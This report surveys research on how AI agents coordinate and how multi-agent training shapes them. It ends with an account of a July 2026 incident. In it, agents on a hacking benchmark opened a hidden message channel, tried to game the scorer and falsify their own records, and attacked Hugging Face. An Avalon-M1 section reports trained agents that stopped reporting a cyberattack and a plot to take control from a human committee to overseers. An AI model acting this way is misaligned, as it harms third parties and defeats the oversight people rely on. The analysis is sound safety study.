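Finally, one agent can commit to a choice early and stick to it, leaving its partner to adjust. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) trained agents that learned to do this. In their version of Overcooked, two cooks who can't communicate must make one of three salads, each of which needs an ingredient from each cook's side of the kitchen. The researchers began with simple partners that always make the same salad. Agents trained with these partners learned to wait, and they committed to a salad after their partner did in 85.5% of games.

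Two such followers would wait for each other. Biswas and colleagues therefore trained another agent with a group of followers that they kept unchanged. This agent learned to lead. It committed first in 79.6% of games, and when it did, the follower took up its choice 84% of the time. Agents trained with other methods committed first in only 23% to 46% of games with followers, and these pairs often got stuck.

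Biswas and colleagues also tested a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which had no training for this kitchen. It received a written description of the kitchen and chose from actions such as "pick up" and "wait", while a program handled the walking. Its partners were all simple programs or agents trained for the game, not people or other language models.

The language model succeeded in 100% of games with partners that always made the same salad. With adaptive partners that could make every salad, it succeeded in 89%, slightly more than the trained leader's 82%. Taking the initiative was enough with the adaptive partners, since they could follow whatever the model chose.

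The third test used a larger kitchen, where each adaptive partner could make only two of the six salads. The language model's success rate fell to 33%, while an agent trained with such partners reached 77%. The trained agent had learned to test its partner by picking up and holding one ingredient. If the partner could use that ingredient, it typically fetched the matching one after 12 steps, and otherwise it took 29. The trained agent could then switch to a different salad.

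The language model did learn something about its partners, as its success rate rose from 16% in the first game with a partner to 46% in the fifth. Its overall result was similar to those of agents trained only with fixed partners, which succeeded in 28% to 41% of games. The 77% therefore reflects the value of practising with adaptive partners more than a weakness peculiar to language models. The trained agent had practised in the same kitchen with partners much like those in the test.

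Some evidence suggests that the trained method also works with people. In games with 25 volunteers, the trained agent delivered the dish 79.6% of the time, compared with 52.0% for an agent that used a rival method. The language model did not take part in these games. However, Biswas and colleagues cite a mathematical result by Robert Loftin and Frans Oliehoek that no learning method can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner.

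### Partners that can talk

Language models can talk to each other, which should make adjusting to a partner much easier than it was for the cooks in these experiments, who could only watch each other. Davidson and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL and Microsoft Research tested this with 32 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek.

Two agents had to find a way through a maze on a six-by-six grid, usually in seven to nine steps. Each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents had up to 50 turns to talk, and they could take only one step at a time, after both had agreed to it. Nobody told them how to describe the maze or format their messages. Another language model read each conversation and extracted the route, and software then checked the route under many possible ways of numbering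 the squares.

To separate skill at mazes from skill at collaboration, Davidson and colleagues also had each model solve mazes alone. With the full map, about half the models were nearly perfect. When one agent received both incomplete maps, about a third of the models did significantly worse. When each model had to work with a copy of itself, almost all did worse than they had alone.

The table shows how some of these pairs did. The partial score gives credit for getting part of the way. If the shortest route has eight steps and the pair stops two steps from the goal, it scores 0.75.

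| Model, paired with a copy of itself | Mazes solved | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 0.99 |
| Grok-3-mini | 82% | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% | 0.85 |
| o3 | 66% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 0.48 |
| Grok-3 | 13% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1% | 0.39 |

GPT-4.1-mini could solve these mazes alone, but two copies of it almost never solved one together. Grok-3-mini did far better than the larger Grok-3, so size alone did not determine how well models worked together. Performance seemed to drop most in distilled models, which are trained to imitate a larger model.

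In one conversation between two copies of Grok-3, the pair failed because the agents used different orders for coordinates. The first agent gave each square's row and then its column, without saying so, while the second put the column first. The mistake did not show at once because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same squares in either order. But the square that one agent called (1,2) was (2,1) to the other.

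Linguists call making sure that both sides understand a message the same way grounding. The strongest models did this at the start. In its first message, o3 explained how it numbered the squares, gave its starting position, asked for the missing information and proposed a next step. GPT-4.1-mini explained only what the symbols on its map meant.

Davidson and colleagues had language models rate conversations from 53 pairings of agents working through a maze, looking for signs of grounding such as sharing maps and agreeing on the start and the goal. Pairings with more grounding tended to get further through the maze, with a correlation of 0.69. Planning more than three moves ahead helped only when the agents had established this grounding. The correlation doesn't show that grounding caused the progress, because a stronger model might both explain itself better and make fewer mistakes.

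Davidson and colleagues got better evidence by having o3 write the first message of a conversation and then replacing it with a weaker model. The weaker models did much better with this one message, even though o3 had seen only half the map and so could not have given away the route. Bringing in o3 partway through a conversation between two weak models helped less, and the later it joined, the less it helped.

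Who spoke first also mattered when o3 stayed for the whole conversation. o3 and GPT-4.1-mini solved 52% of mazes when o3 spoke first and 31% when it spoke second. A strong agent can do worse by adapting to its partner. When o3 spoke second, it partly copied GPT-4.1-mini's vaguer style and planned only the next few steps.

Agreeing too easily can also make a pair do worse. Both agents had to approve every step, so the stronger one could have vetoed any bad move, but most pairs of a stronger and a weaker model still did worse than two copies of the stronger model. In one conversation, a Gemini model misread its own map and wrongly corrected GPT-4.1, which accepted the correction. Grok-3-mini was a better partner partly because it challenged wrong moves. When a Gemini model wrongly rejected one of its suggestions, Grok-3-mini went back over the map with it until the Gemini model recognized the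 mistake.

The size of the gap is uncertain. An agent working alone could review its whole route before submitting it, but a pair's move counted as soon as both agents had agreed to it, so some of the gap may come from pairs having no chance to correct mistakes. The checking software also could not parse some conversations, including the few that GPT-5 failed. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 did almost as well in a pair as alone, even on ten-by-ten grids, so today's best models may solve such mazes easily. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the gap is wider in real work, for example when two coding agents can each see only some of a program's files and have to agree on how to name things.

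### How a convention spreads through a group

When two agents settle on giving the row first, they have made a small convention. In a larger group, each agent meets only some of the others, so it is less obvious how they could all adopt the same convention.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired language-model agents at random and had each choose a name from a list. A pair gained points if both chose the same name and lost points otherwise. Each agent could remember only its own recent rounds, but populations still came to use a single name. Some names became the shared choice more often than others, even when agents tested individually showed no preference for them.

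The researchers then added a committed minority, a group of agents that used a different name whatever the others did. If the minority was large enough, everyone else switched to its name. The size needed depended on the model.

A simple calculation shows why the size of the committed group matters so much. Suppose each ordinary agent uses whichever of two names was more common among its last five partners. If 10% of a large population is committed to the new name, an ordinary agent rarely meets three or more committed agents in five, and the new name never spreads beyond about 11% of the population. If 25% is committed, about one ordinary agent in ten switches at first. This raises the new name's share to 33%, so more agents switch, and the share rises to 40%, 49% and then 61%. Three rounds later, almost everyone uses the new name. The tipping point in this example is about 16.5%. Real language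 models don't follow such a simple rule, so their tipping points will be different.

A convention that works well within a group can also be useless with partners from outside it. Agents have invented their own conventions outside experiments, as in the Hugging Face incident, and newcomers may not understand them. Biswas and colleagues tested this in their kitchen game by training pairs of agents together from scratch. Each agent succeeded in 100% of games with its training partner, but in only 18.75% of games with agents from other pairs. Some agents from different pairs had learned to make the same salad but still could not make it together, probably because each pair had also developed its own private signals.

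## What does training agents together change?

Agents that train together can learn to work very well as a team yet fail with any other partner, as in the kitchen game. The result depends largely on how they are scored in training and which partners they practise with.

### One round of training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A language-model agent's weights determine its policy, which is how it chooses actions. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act at once, so the best policy for each depends on what the others are learning to do.

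In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four copies of a small language model this way. For each problem, eight teams make separate attempts. A team scores 0 if no member reaches the right answer. If at least one does, the team scores 1, minus a penalty of up to 0.25 based on how much of its text allowance it used. For example, a team that succeeds with half its allowance scores 0.875.

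The software then subtracts the eight teams' average score from each team's score and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose two of the eight teams succeed, and ignore the penalty for text. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful team gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ 1.7 and each failed team gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ −0.6. The software adjusts the weights to make everything the successful teams wrote, including messages and private reasoning, more likely, and everything the failed teams wrote less likely. All the agents continue with the new weights. If all eight teams get the same score, that problem doesn't change the weights.

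### Who deserves the credit

A shared reward gives every agent the team's score, even an agent that did nothing useful. A difference reward gives each agent the team's score minus what the team would have scored without it. Suppose a team of two agents scores 10, and would have scored 10 without agent A but only 4 without agent B. A shared reward gives both agents 10, while a difference reward gives A 0 and B 6.

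| Agent | Team's score without this agent | Shared reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

The difference reward looks fairer, but it requires measuring or estimating what the team would have scored without each agent. For a team of nine on a five-hour job, measuring that could take nine more runs. The reward can also be misleading when agents duplicate each other's work. If A and B find the same fault in a program, removing either one doesn't change the team's score, so both get 0 even though the team needed one of them to find it.

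A shared reward can still work because the software compares many teams. If A's habit makes no difference, it appears about as often in failed teams as in successful ones, so its effects on the weights roughly cancel. B's habit appears more often in successful teams, so training makes it more likely. This takes many attempts, and larger teams need more because each agent has a smaller effect on the result.

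Developers can also score communication directly. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a method in which a team must choose the best option from a table of ratings, but each agent sees only part of the table. The software scores each agent's messages and collects private answers from each agent to check whether the agent used what its teammates shared.

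### When agents keep information to themselves

Jha and colleagues' first task shows why the choice of reward matters. Each of four agents receives a number from 1 to 99, and the team succeeds if any member submits all four numbers in order. Sorting the numbers is easy, so the difficulty is in sharing them with each other.

Teams trained with a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% when each agent was rewarded only for submitting a correct list itself. An agent's number is useful only to its teammates, so under the individual reward, sending it earned the agent nothing. As training went on, more agents read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually stopped sending altogether. Jha and colleagues compare this to a public goods game, in which everyone would be better off if all contributed, but each player does better by not contributing.

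Agents with the shared reward learned the opposite. Early in training, about half of the teams had a member that never sent its number. By the end, in about 80% of teams each agent broadcast its number exactly once, and almost none checked for messages first. Training a model to imitate successful teams worked less well, succeeding 35% of the time. Such a model also copies the unnecessary messages those teams sent.

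In the second task, agents searched for an exit among 27 dead-end rooms, and individual rewards worked about as well as a shared one. Jha and colleagues expected this because a teammate's report of a dead end helps an agent reach the exit. That explains why an agent would read reports but not why it would send them. The agents started from a model already trained on examples of scripted explorers announcing their routes and dead ends, so individual rewards may just have preserved this habit.

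Communication helped in the search. Teams trained without messages succeeded 19 percentage points less often, and they did especially badly when the exit was behind the last door on the list, because their members tended to try the first door. Four communicating agents did somewhat better than the best of four agents trained alone, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With six agents, the advantage was about seven points and was statistically significant. Without the scripted demonstrations, four-agent teams had no significant advantage.

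The trained habits also worked in teams of eight, where the shared-reward model solved the number task more than 20 times as often as the imitating model. With 16 agents, every method did poorly. If each message has a 90% chance of getting through and being recorded correctly, an agent in a team of four collects the three numbers it needs 73% of the time, while an agent in a team of 16 collects all 15 it needs only 21% of the time. The models were very small, and Jha and colleagues trained each version only once, so another training run could give different results.

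### Training a whole organisation

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) used a shared reward to train a model with 120 billion weights on much longer jobs. An orchestrator, called the CEO, hires up to eight specialists. All the agents run on the same weights, so a specialist differs from the CEO only in its context. The agents share files and a message board, and each gets credit for the organisation's total reward.

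Each job had a deadline, which rose from two hours to just over five during training. An organisation gained nothing by finishing early, but it could earn more by getting more done in time, so it had a reason to divide the work. The researchers also penalised a CEO that hired fewer specialists than its budget allowed, so we can't tell from the training whether the model would have chosen to build a team on its own.

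Over 200 rounds of training, the model's average score on 16 benchmarks it had not trained on rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. An organisation with eight specialists beat a single agent on 12 of the 16 and scored 3.6 points higher on average across all 16. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model in a different way, did worse as an organisation on 12 of the 16. This suggests that training helped the model use a team, although Zarov and colleagues note that Nemotron may just have had trouble with unfamiliar software. Most of the gain over a single agent came from the extra computation, and the organisation's clearest advantage was speed.

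Training also changed how the organisations worked. In software projects, "lead" roles rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. These leads built more than they managed, writing much of the program themselves while others tested it or added to it. Specialists read a lead's transcript 15 times as often as another colleague's. Across all tasks, the share of organisations in which an agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%.

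Zarov and colleagues also measured how an organisation's activity grows with the number of specialists, N. They fitted curves of the form N^β, where β is 1 if a quantity grows in proportion to N.

| Quantity | β | Effect of doubling the specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 0.41 | 1.3 times as many |
| Pairs of agents exchanging direct messages | 1.02 | 2.0 times as many |
| Reads of the shared archive | 1.13 | 2.2 times as many |

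Posts on the message board grew even faster than archive reads. Overall, public communication grew faster than the group, private contacts grew in step with it, and code grew more slowly. Code grew more slowly partly because many jobs had a fixed target, such as rewriting an existing program in another language, which more agents cannot make bigger. In open-ended jobs β was 0.66, compared with 0.31 in jobs with a fixed answer or specification. Leaving the CEO out of the agent count also lowers the figure. If code grew in proportion to all the agents, including the CEO, this method would give a β of about 0.73. More lines of code also do not necessarily make a better program.

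The researchers lacked the resources to train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison, so their results cannot show how much of the improvement came from training the agents as a team and how much came simply from training them.

### What the large developers have disclosed

OpenAI has said much less about its own method. In June 2025, Noam Brown compared AI systems to cavemen because they worked in isolation. Understanding AI reports that he thought most research on cooperating agents relied on too much handholding to work at a larger scale. He said OpenAI's training with other agents and messaging tools now worked mainly because the models had become more general and powerful.

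He did not say what else had changed. His account, as Understanding AI reports it, also leaves out how OpenAI scores the agents and whether they practise only with copies of themselves. Those details matter because the number task showed that the same agents with the same messaging tools can learn to share or stay silent depending on the reward.

Zarov and colleagues describe two other developers' methods. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trained only the orchestrator in Kimi K2.5's Agent Swarm and kept its helpers' weights fixed. The Kimi team said it did this because credit is difficult to assign and training is unstable. The orchestrator can direct up to a hundred helpers, but they do not learn to work with one another. DeepSeek trained V4.1 Flash with a reward for the team's result, a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for slowness.

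### Why partners trained together can fail with strangers

A game called Cat and Dog shows how training can produce a private convention. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. She can signal by turning a light on or off at no penalty, or take a 5-point penalty to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points, and a wrong one loses them 10. Either player can also give up for a small reward.

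Two agents that train together can learn that turning the light on means cat, and they will then score 10 every time. Another pair can just as easily learn that it means dog. If an Alice from one pair plays with a Bob from the other, every guess is wrong and they score −10. With a stranger, using the light scores 10p − 10(1 − p) on average, where p is the chance that both use the same code. This exceeds the 5 points from removing the wall only when p is above 75%. If the two codes are equally likely, the average is 0.

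Zero-shot coordination is the problem of training agents separately so that they will work together the first time they meet. The developers may agree on a general training method beforehand, but not on what their agents will do in a particular game. One method, other-play, randomly swaps equivalent labels during training, so that Alice's "on" sometimes reaches Bob as "off". A code that depends on the label then fails half the time, and the agents learn to remove the wall instead. Jha and colleagues similarly gave agents random names in every attempt, which prevented habits such as always reporting to agent 1.

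Another method, off-belief learning, trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random. Bob then learns nothing from the light, and Alice has no reason to use it. But the agents also ignore useful conventions they could have formed during the game.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do this without special training. Most scored well below the guaranteed 5 points when playing Cat and Dog with a different model. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that neither code was better but chose "on" for cat as the usual one, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "on" for dog as the natural convention. Models that wrote programs to play the game often relied on alphabetical order. That also fails if one agent's description is in German, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze*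 (cat).

Models did worse when they were told that their partner was a copy of themselves. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases without this information, but in only about 5% with it. In the other cases, it turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. Stronger models were not reliably better. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe solution, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

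Hayler and colleagues then added a short set of principles to every agent's prompt, telling it to avoid actions that depend on an arbitrary convention. The models now consistently removed the wall. Across nine coordination games, the principles reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But they also made agents too cautious in games that reward forming a convention during play, and they work only if separate developers agree to use them.

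### Influencing how another agent learns

Zero-shot methods prepare an agent for a partner it has never met. When two agents learn from repeated encounters, each can influence what the other learns. This is called opponent shaping, even when the other agent is a partner.

Suppose two agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each scores 3, and if neither does, each scores 1. If only one cooperates, it scores 0 and the other scores 5. An agent that takes its partner's behaviour as given will learn not to cooperate, because not cooperating scores higher in any single round, whatever the partner does. If both agents learn this, each scores 1.

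Now suppose agent A copies what B did in the previous round. B scores 3 a round if it always cooperates and about 1 if it never does, so B's training pushes it towards cooperation, and A benefits too. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy a to improve V(a, b), its expected score when its partner uses policy b. A shaping agent also accounts for how its behaviour changes its partner's policy, so it improves V(a, b + Δb(a)), where Δb(a) is that change.

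An agent can also use shaping to exploit its partner. If agents A and B have to divide 10 points and A rejects any offer below 8, B will learn to offer 8, because 2 points are better than none. A shared reward removes this incentive, since A cannot gain at B's expense, but agents with different owners don't normally share a reward. Another agent can affect a deployed language model's weights only if the operator later trains the model on records of their encounters.

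### Does the habit of cooperating carry over?

Some of what agents learn with copies of themselves carries over to new work. Copies of Avalon-M1 also acted as leads and reviewers in tasks outside its training. The share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help teammates also rose, from 10% to almost 60%.

Zarov and colleagues also tested the model in games it had not trained on. In two of them, it cooperated less at the end of training than it had earlier. One was a stag hunt with eight players, in which hunting the stag earns a high score only if at least six take part, while hunting a hare always earns 4 points. The share of agents that chose the stag fell from 98% early in training to 56% at the end. Their reasoning showed more concern that others would not join, but no more self-interest. In the other game, agents could contribute to a common fund, and they gave 81% of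 their points halfway through training but only about 50% at the end. When they could also punish players who gave too little, they gave 94% to 97% throughout training.

The results were also mixed when two teams competed. Early in training, agents spent 56% of their points on harming the other team. That fell to 10% to 12% by the end, but they never put more than 1% into a pool that would have helped both teams.

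Other tests measured whether agents would follow their peers towards a goal no user had set. In a simulated evaluation, other agents pressed the model to join a cyberattack. It refused at every stage of training, but it stopped reporting the attack. An agent alerted the people in charge in 77% of runs early in training and in none by the end. In a scenario about taking control away from a human committee, every early run included a complaint to an independent inspector or the committee, but from the midpoint of training at most 7% of runs did. In a third scenario, about a doctored safety report, the rate of reporting to the regulator fell and then mostly recovered.

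Zarov and colleagues suggest that agents stopped reporting because nothing in their training rewarded contact with anyone outside the organisation. Without a model trained alone on the same tasks for comparison, we can't tell whether the shared reward caused this or whether any long training would have had the same effect.

The link to OpenAI's agents is also partly conjecture. Understanding AI connects OpenAI's multi-agent training with the Hugging Face attack, in which agents helped peers without instructions to do so. The connection is plausible, but OpenAI has not published a comparison with the same model trained alone. Understanding AI also raises the possibility that outsiders could trick a collaborative model into working against its own user. Neither Jha and colleagues nor Zarov and colleagues tested their agents with partners from another developer. A developer could test this by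 training one copy of a model alone and another in teams, then having each work with unfamiliar agents whose owners have different goals.

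## What have agents done when they organised themselves?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to cooperate or attack anyone. They sent one another over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, leaving unusually detailed evidence of how the group formed, divided its work and made its rules.

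Much of that evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's offices, where they studied the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. AI agents did most of the reading, so many of their counts are estimates. OpenAI released its own report the same day, 26 August, with more detail about how it had trained the models.

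### Impossible tasks and a mistaken belief

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a target program and a known flaw in it. The agent must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, and submit it as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of these agents from 7 July, each in its own closed environment. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

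Some of the tasks had no solution. In one, the flaw affected only data that the program threw away, so exploiting it could not reveal the flag. ExploitGym's developers did not intend this, and estimate that it affects 30% to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. If this figure counts each task once, agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. Agents with more time to work were also more likely to join the board.

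An agent with an impossible task and plenty of time began to look for other ways to pass. All the agents downloaded software through one shared service. Some noticed traces of other agents there and realised they could use the service to leave notes for one another.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. Wijk and colleagues understand that the agents could have submitted these flags for full marks. But the agents had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI had not set up such a check. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned", because they believed the scorer would notice and disqualify them.

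The agents therefore spent the following days trying to overcome an obstacle that did not exist. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, influence the scorer, and falsify the records of their own actions. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The contact list that the agents in the Australian study pursued did not exist either, but people told those agents so. Nobody at OpenAI could correct the July agents' mistake without knowing that the agents were discussing it.

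### How a request for help became an organisation

The main board began late on 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a short message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The founder, which called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, did not realise that it had started the activity. It reasoned that many agents must have discovered messaging at the same time.

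Most messages were brief strings of capital letters and abbreviations, but other agents often seemed to understand them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models and had similar tasks. A shared model doesn't guarantee understanding, since the two copies of Grok-3 in the maze experiment mixed up rows and columns. The test also gave the July agents a common vocabulary.

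About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task as the founder arrived. It could use much more computation before it had to stop, and it asked for the founder's notes. The founder decided that the newcomer could "take over research" and sent a file with its findings and current projects, which let the work continue after the founder's run ended. The newcomer noted that it did not need to repeat what the founder had already checked.

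The successor soon complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and began assigning work. It sent hundreds of assignments to named agents, which often passed parts on to others. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July as other coordinators became busier.

Wijk and colleagues examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that began with this coordinator, either directly or through other agents. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. The coordinator was clearly important, but most of the sampled agents had received no work from it, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

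The table shows the kinds of messages the agents sent between 7 and 13 July, based on their opening words. It leaves out 5,161 files and the entries that the investigators' software could not classify.

| Kind of message | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, news and ideas | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Assignments, plans, holds and vetoes | 3,810 | 5% |
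| Automatic reports | 3,115 | 4% |

Judging by these numbers, the agents used the board more for discussion than for giving each other orders. But the numbers understate the effect of coordination, because one assignment can occupy an agent for hours, while many answers change nothing.

### Rules the agents made for themselves

As the board grew, agents had trouble finding messages meant for them. On the evening of 9 July, one agent set up a mailbox, a separate place on the board for its own messages, and announced it. No other agent ever used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same problem and set up its own mailbox, apparently unaware of the first. It told the other agents how to leave messages there. A few minutes later, it went to reply to another agent, found that agent had no mailbox, and sent an ordinary message instead.

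The colleague started using the second agent's mailbox about five hours later and set up its own by 11 July. Meanwhile, other agents copied the idea. One agent looked at another's new mailbox seven minutes after it appeared and made its own, reasoning that its messages would be easier to find in a shorter list. That mailbox eventually collected 124 entries. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent about 19,500 messages using mailboxes.

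Mailboxes spread without a committed minority, which a new name needed in Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli's experiments. One agent can start a convention like this much more easily because trying a mailbox takes almost no effort, whereas agents lost points when their names didn't match. An agent can also explain how a mailbox works in the same message that announces it.

Other rules concerned things that several agents wanted to change. An agent posted HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, STOP to end an activity, or VETO to block a proposal. Some shared files had an owner, the only agent supposed to change them. This is the single-writer rule from the stock-count example, but no software enforced it here.

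These rules sometimes worked well. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner, agent B, was not responding. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only B could write there. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, then announced a countdown so that others could object. Nobody did, and D restored the file. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over.

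At other times, agents followed the procedure but defeated its purpose. One agent announced a riskier action and promised to wait for vetoes, but went ahead after about 40 seconds when none had arrived. A language-model agent can spend that long on a single step, and the others would have seen the proposal only if they happened to check the board in time.

Agents also ignored holds or failed to notice them. One agent found that somebody had changed its files despite its HOLD, so a job it had prepared was about to run the wrong code. Another saw many agents breaking a hold but chose to obey it. A software lock like those in Claude Code's agent teams would have blocked the changes even if other agents had missed or ignored the hold.

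Another weakness was that any agent could post under any name. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an unwanted action. Within about an hour, an agent began signing its messages cryptographically. It kept one key secret and published another that anyone could use to check its signatures. If two messages had valid signatures from the same key, readers could be confident that the same agent had written both.

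By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. But nothing proved that an agent was entitled to the name it used when it published its first key. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature, so the signature gave no protection.

### The attack and what it achieved

On 9 July, the founder noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain useful information and asked whether anyone could get access. The next morning, an agent found working login details for Hugging Face and posted them. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a weakness in the company's systems. After a second agent confirmed and shared the discovery, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

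The agents divided the attack into parts they called "lanes", and several coordinators assigned agents to them. By that afternoon, about 60% of messages and files on the board were about the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents gained control of parts of Hugging Face's live systems, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code.

None of this gave them a way to pass their tasks. The successor had some agents look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the computers running their test, but they found none. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

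Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several intermediate goals that one agent could not have reached alone, even with much more time. But the group never found a general way around the scorer during the period studied, and the researchers find it hard to say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

The group had no quick way to check whether a shared result was good. Such a check had helped the successful teams in Park and colleagues' experiments. Agents could tell at once whether a login worked, but not whether the scorer would accept a flag, because scoring began only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped. More than a thousand agents could therefore share the same wrong belief without any of them finding out.

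The group also spread smaller errors. One agent used the time between two waves of restarts to predict the next wave. It persuaded others to hurry their plans, but no restarts came at the predicted time.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Several agents took risks to help others learn about the scorer. One agent had proposed that agents leave behind a small program before submitting their work, so that the program could report to the board on what the scorer did. An agent that tried this could not benefit from the report, because its own run would already be over, and a mistake could make it fail its task. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried it anyway. One wrote "board helps others but we don't need", but wrote "Still add" a few lines later.

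The successor later appointed recruiters to find more volunteers. When they found a promising one, about a dozen agents offered suggestions or sent it files. After the volunteer submitted its task, its program sent back a real but small piece of information, the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

In other experiments, volunteer agents shut down their own target programs to test whether an easier version would replace them. If no easier version appeared, the volunteer could not restore the original and would almost certainly fail. One agent promised to run this test, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it was already poisoned and that the result could help hundreds of agents. The reluctant agent wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" its remaining budget, but it appears to have decided to go ahead.

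Agents also learned from what happened to volunteers. One volunteer tried, as a test, to force a restart of its own environment and never posted again. Over the next ten minutes, other agents expressed increasing worry and then warned everyone not to repeat the test.

Not all agents put the group first. The agent that had proposed the reporting programs removed its own a few minutes before submitting, because it had calculated that the risk to its task outweighed the value of what the others would learn.

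### What the agents wrote about their reasons

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify why 100 agents joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts, from a private dataset | 89 |
| Useful credentials or computer systems | 66 |
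| Looking around in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a share of the divided work | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. A further analysis found that about 60% of the agents were mainly looking for information about the scorer, while about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other attempts. These aims are hard to separate, because an agent might look for another attempt to learn how the scorer had judged it.

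These results differ from the first press reports. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's August report still says the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues give more weight to the agents' interest in the scorer, since the agents could already generate their flags and many were sure that their tasks had no proper solution. Both motives were common, so the disagreement is about which mattered more.

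The agents' written reasoning is useful evidence, because many of them discussed cheating openly there and did not seem to expect the scorer to read it. But a model's explanation of an action does not always give its actual cause. Most of the examples also came from analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying.

### Why did they help one another?

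Ordinary reward-seeking explains much of why agents joined, since nearly all of them were looking for something that might help them pass. Most had the same problem, so a general solution found by any agent would have helped the rest. Even the volunteers often had little to lose, like one that wrote "Our own utility maybe already near zero" because it believed it was poisoned.

But having little to lose doesn't explain why an agent would help. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing, and an experiment would end its run but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. If the agent counts only its own score, it should refuse, because it would give up a small chance for nothing. If it counts everyone's score equally, it should accept, because the group can expect about three more passes. Some volunteers reasoned much as an agent that counts everyone's score equally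 would.

That is the best evidence that agents were concerned for their peers. In their private reasoning, agents described helpful actions as altruistic, and they passed on their notes when their own runs were ending. They rarely asked for anything in return, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents benefiting from others' work without contributing. An agent with no interest in its peers could easily have asked for help with its own task without helping anyone else.

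But only 21 of the 100 joiners cited helping peers as a reason for attacking Hugging Face, so this concern explains the volunteers better than the attack. The models may also have picked up the language of altruism from the human writing they were trained on. And the July agents that helped their peers were trying to help them pass a test, not save them from deletion or shutdown, so the incident is weak evidence that models would protect one another from those threats.

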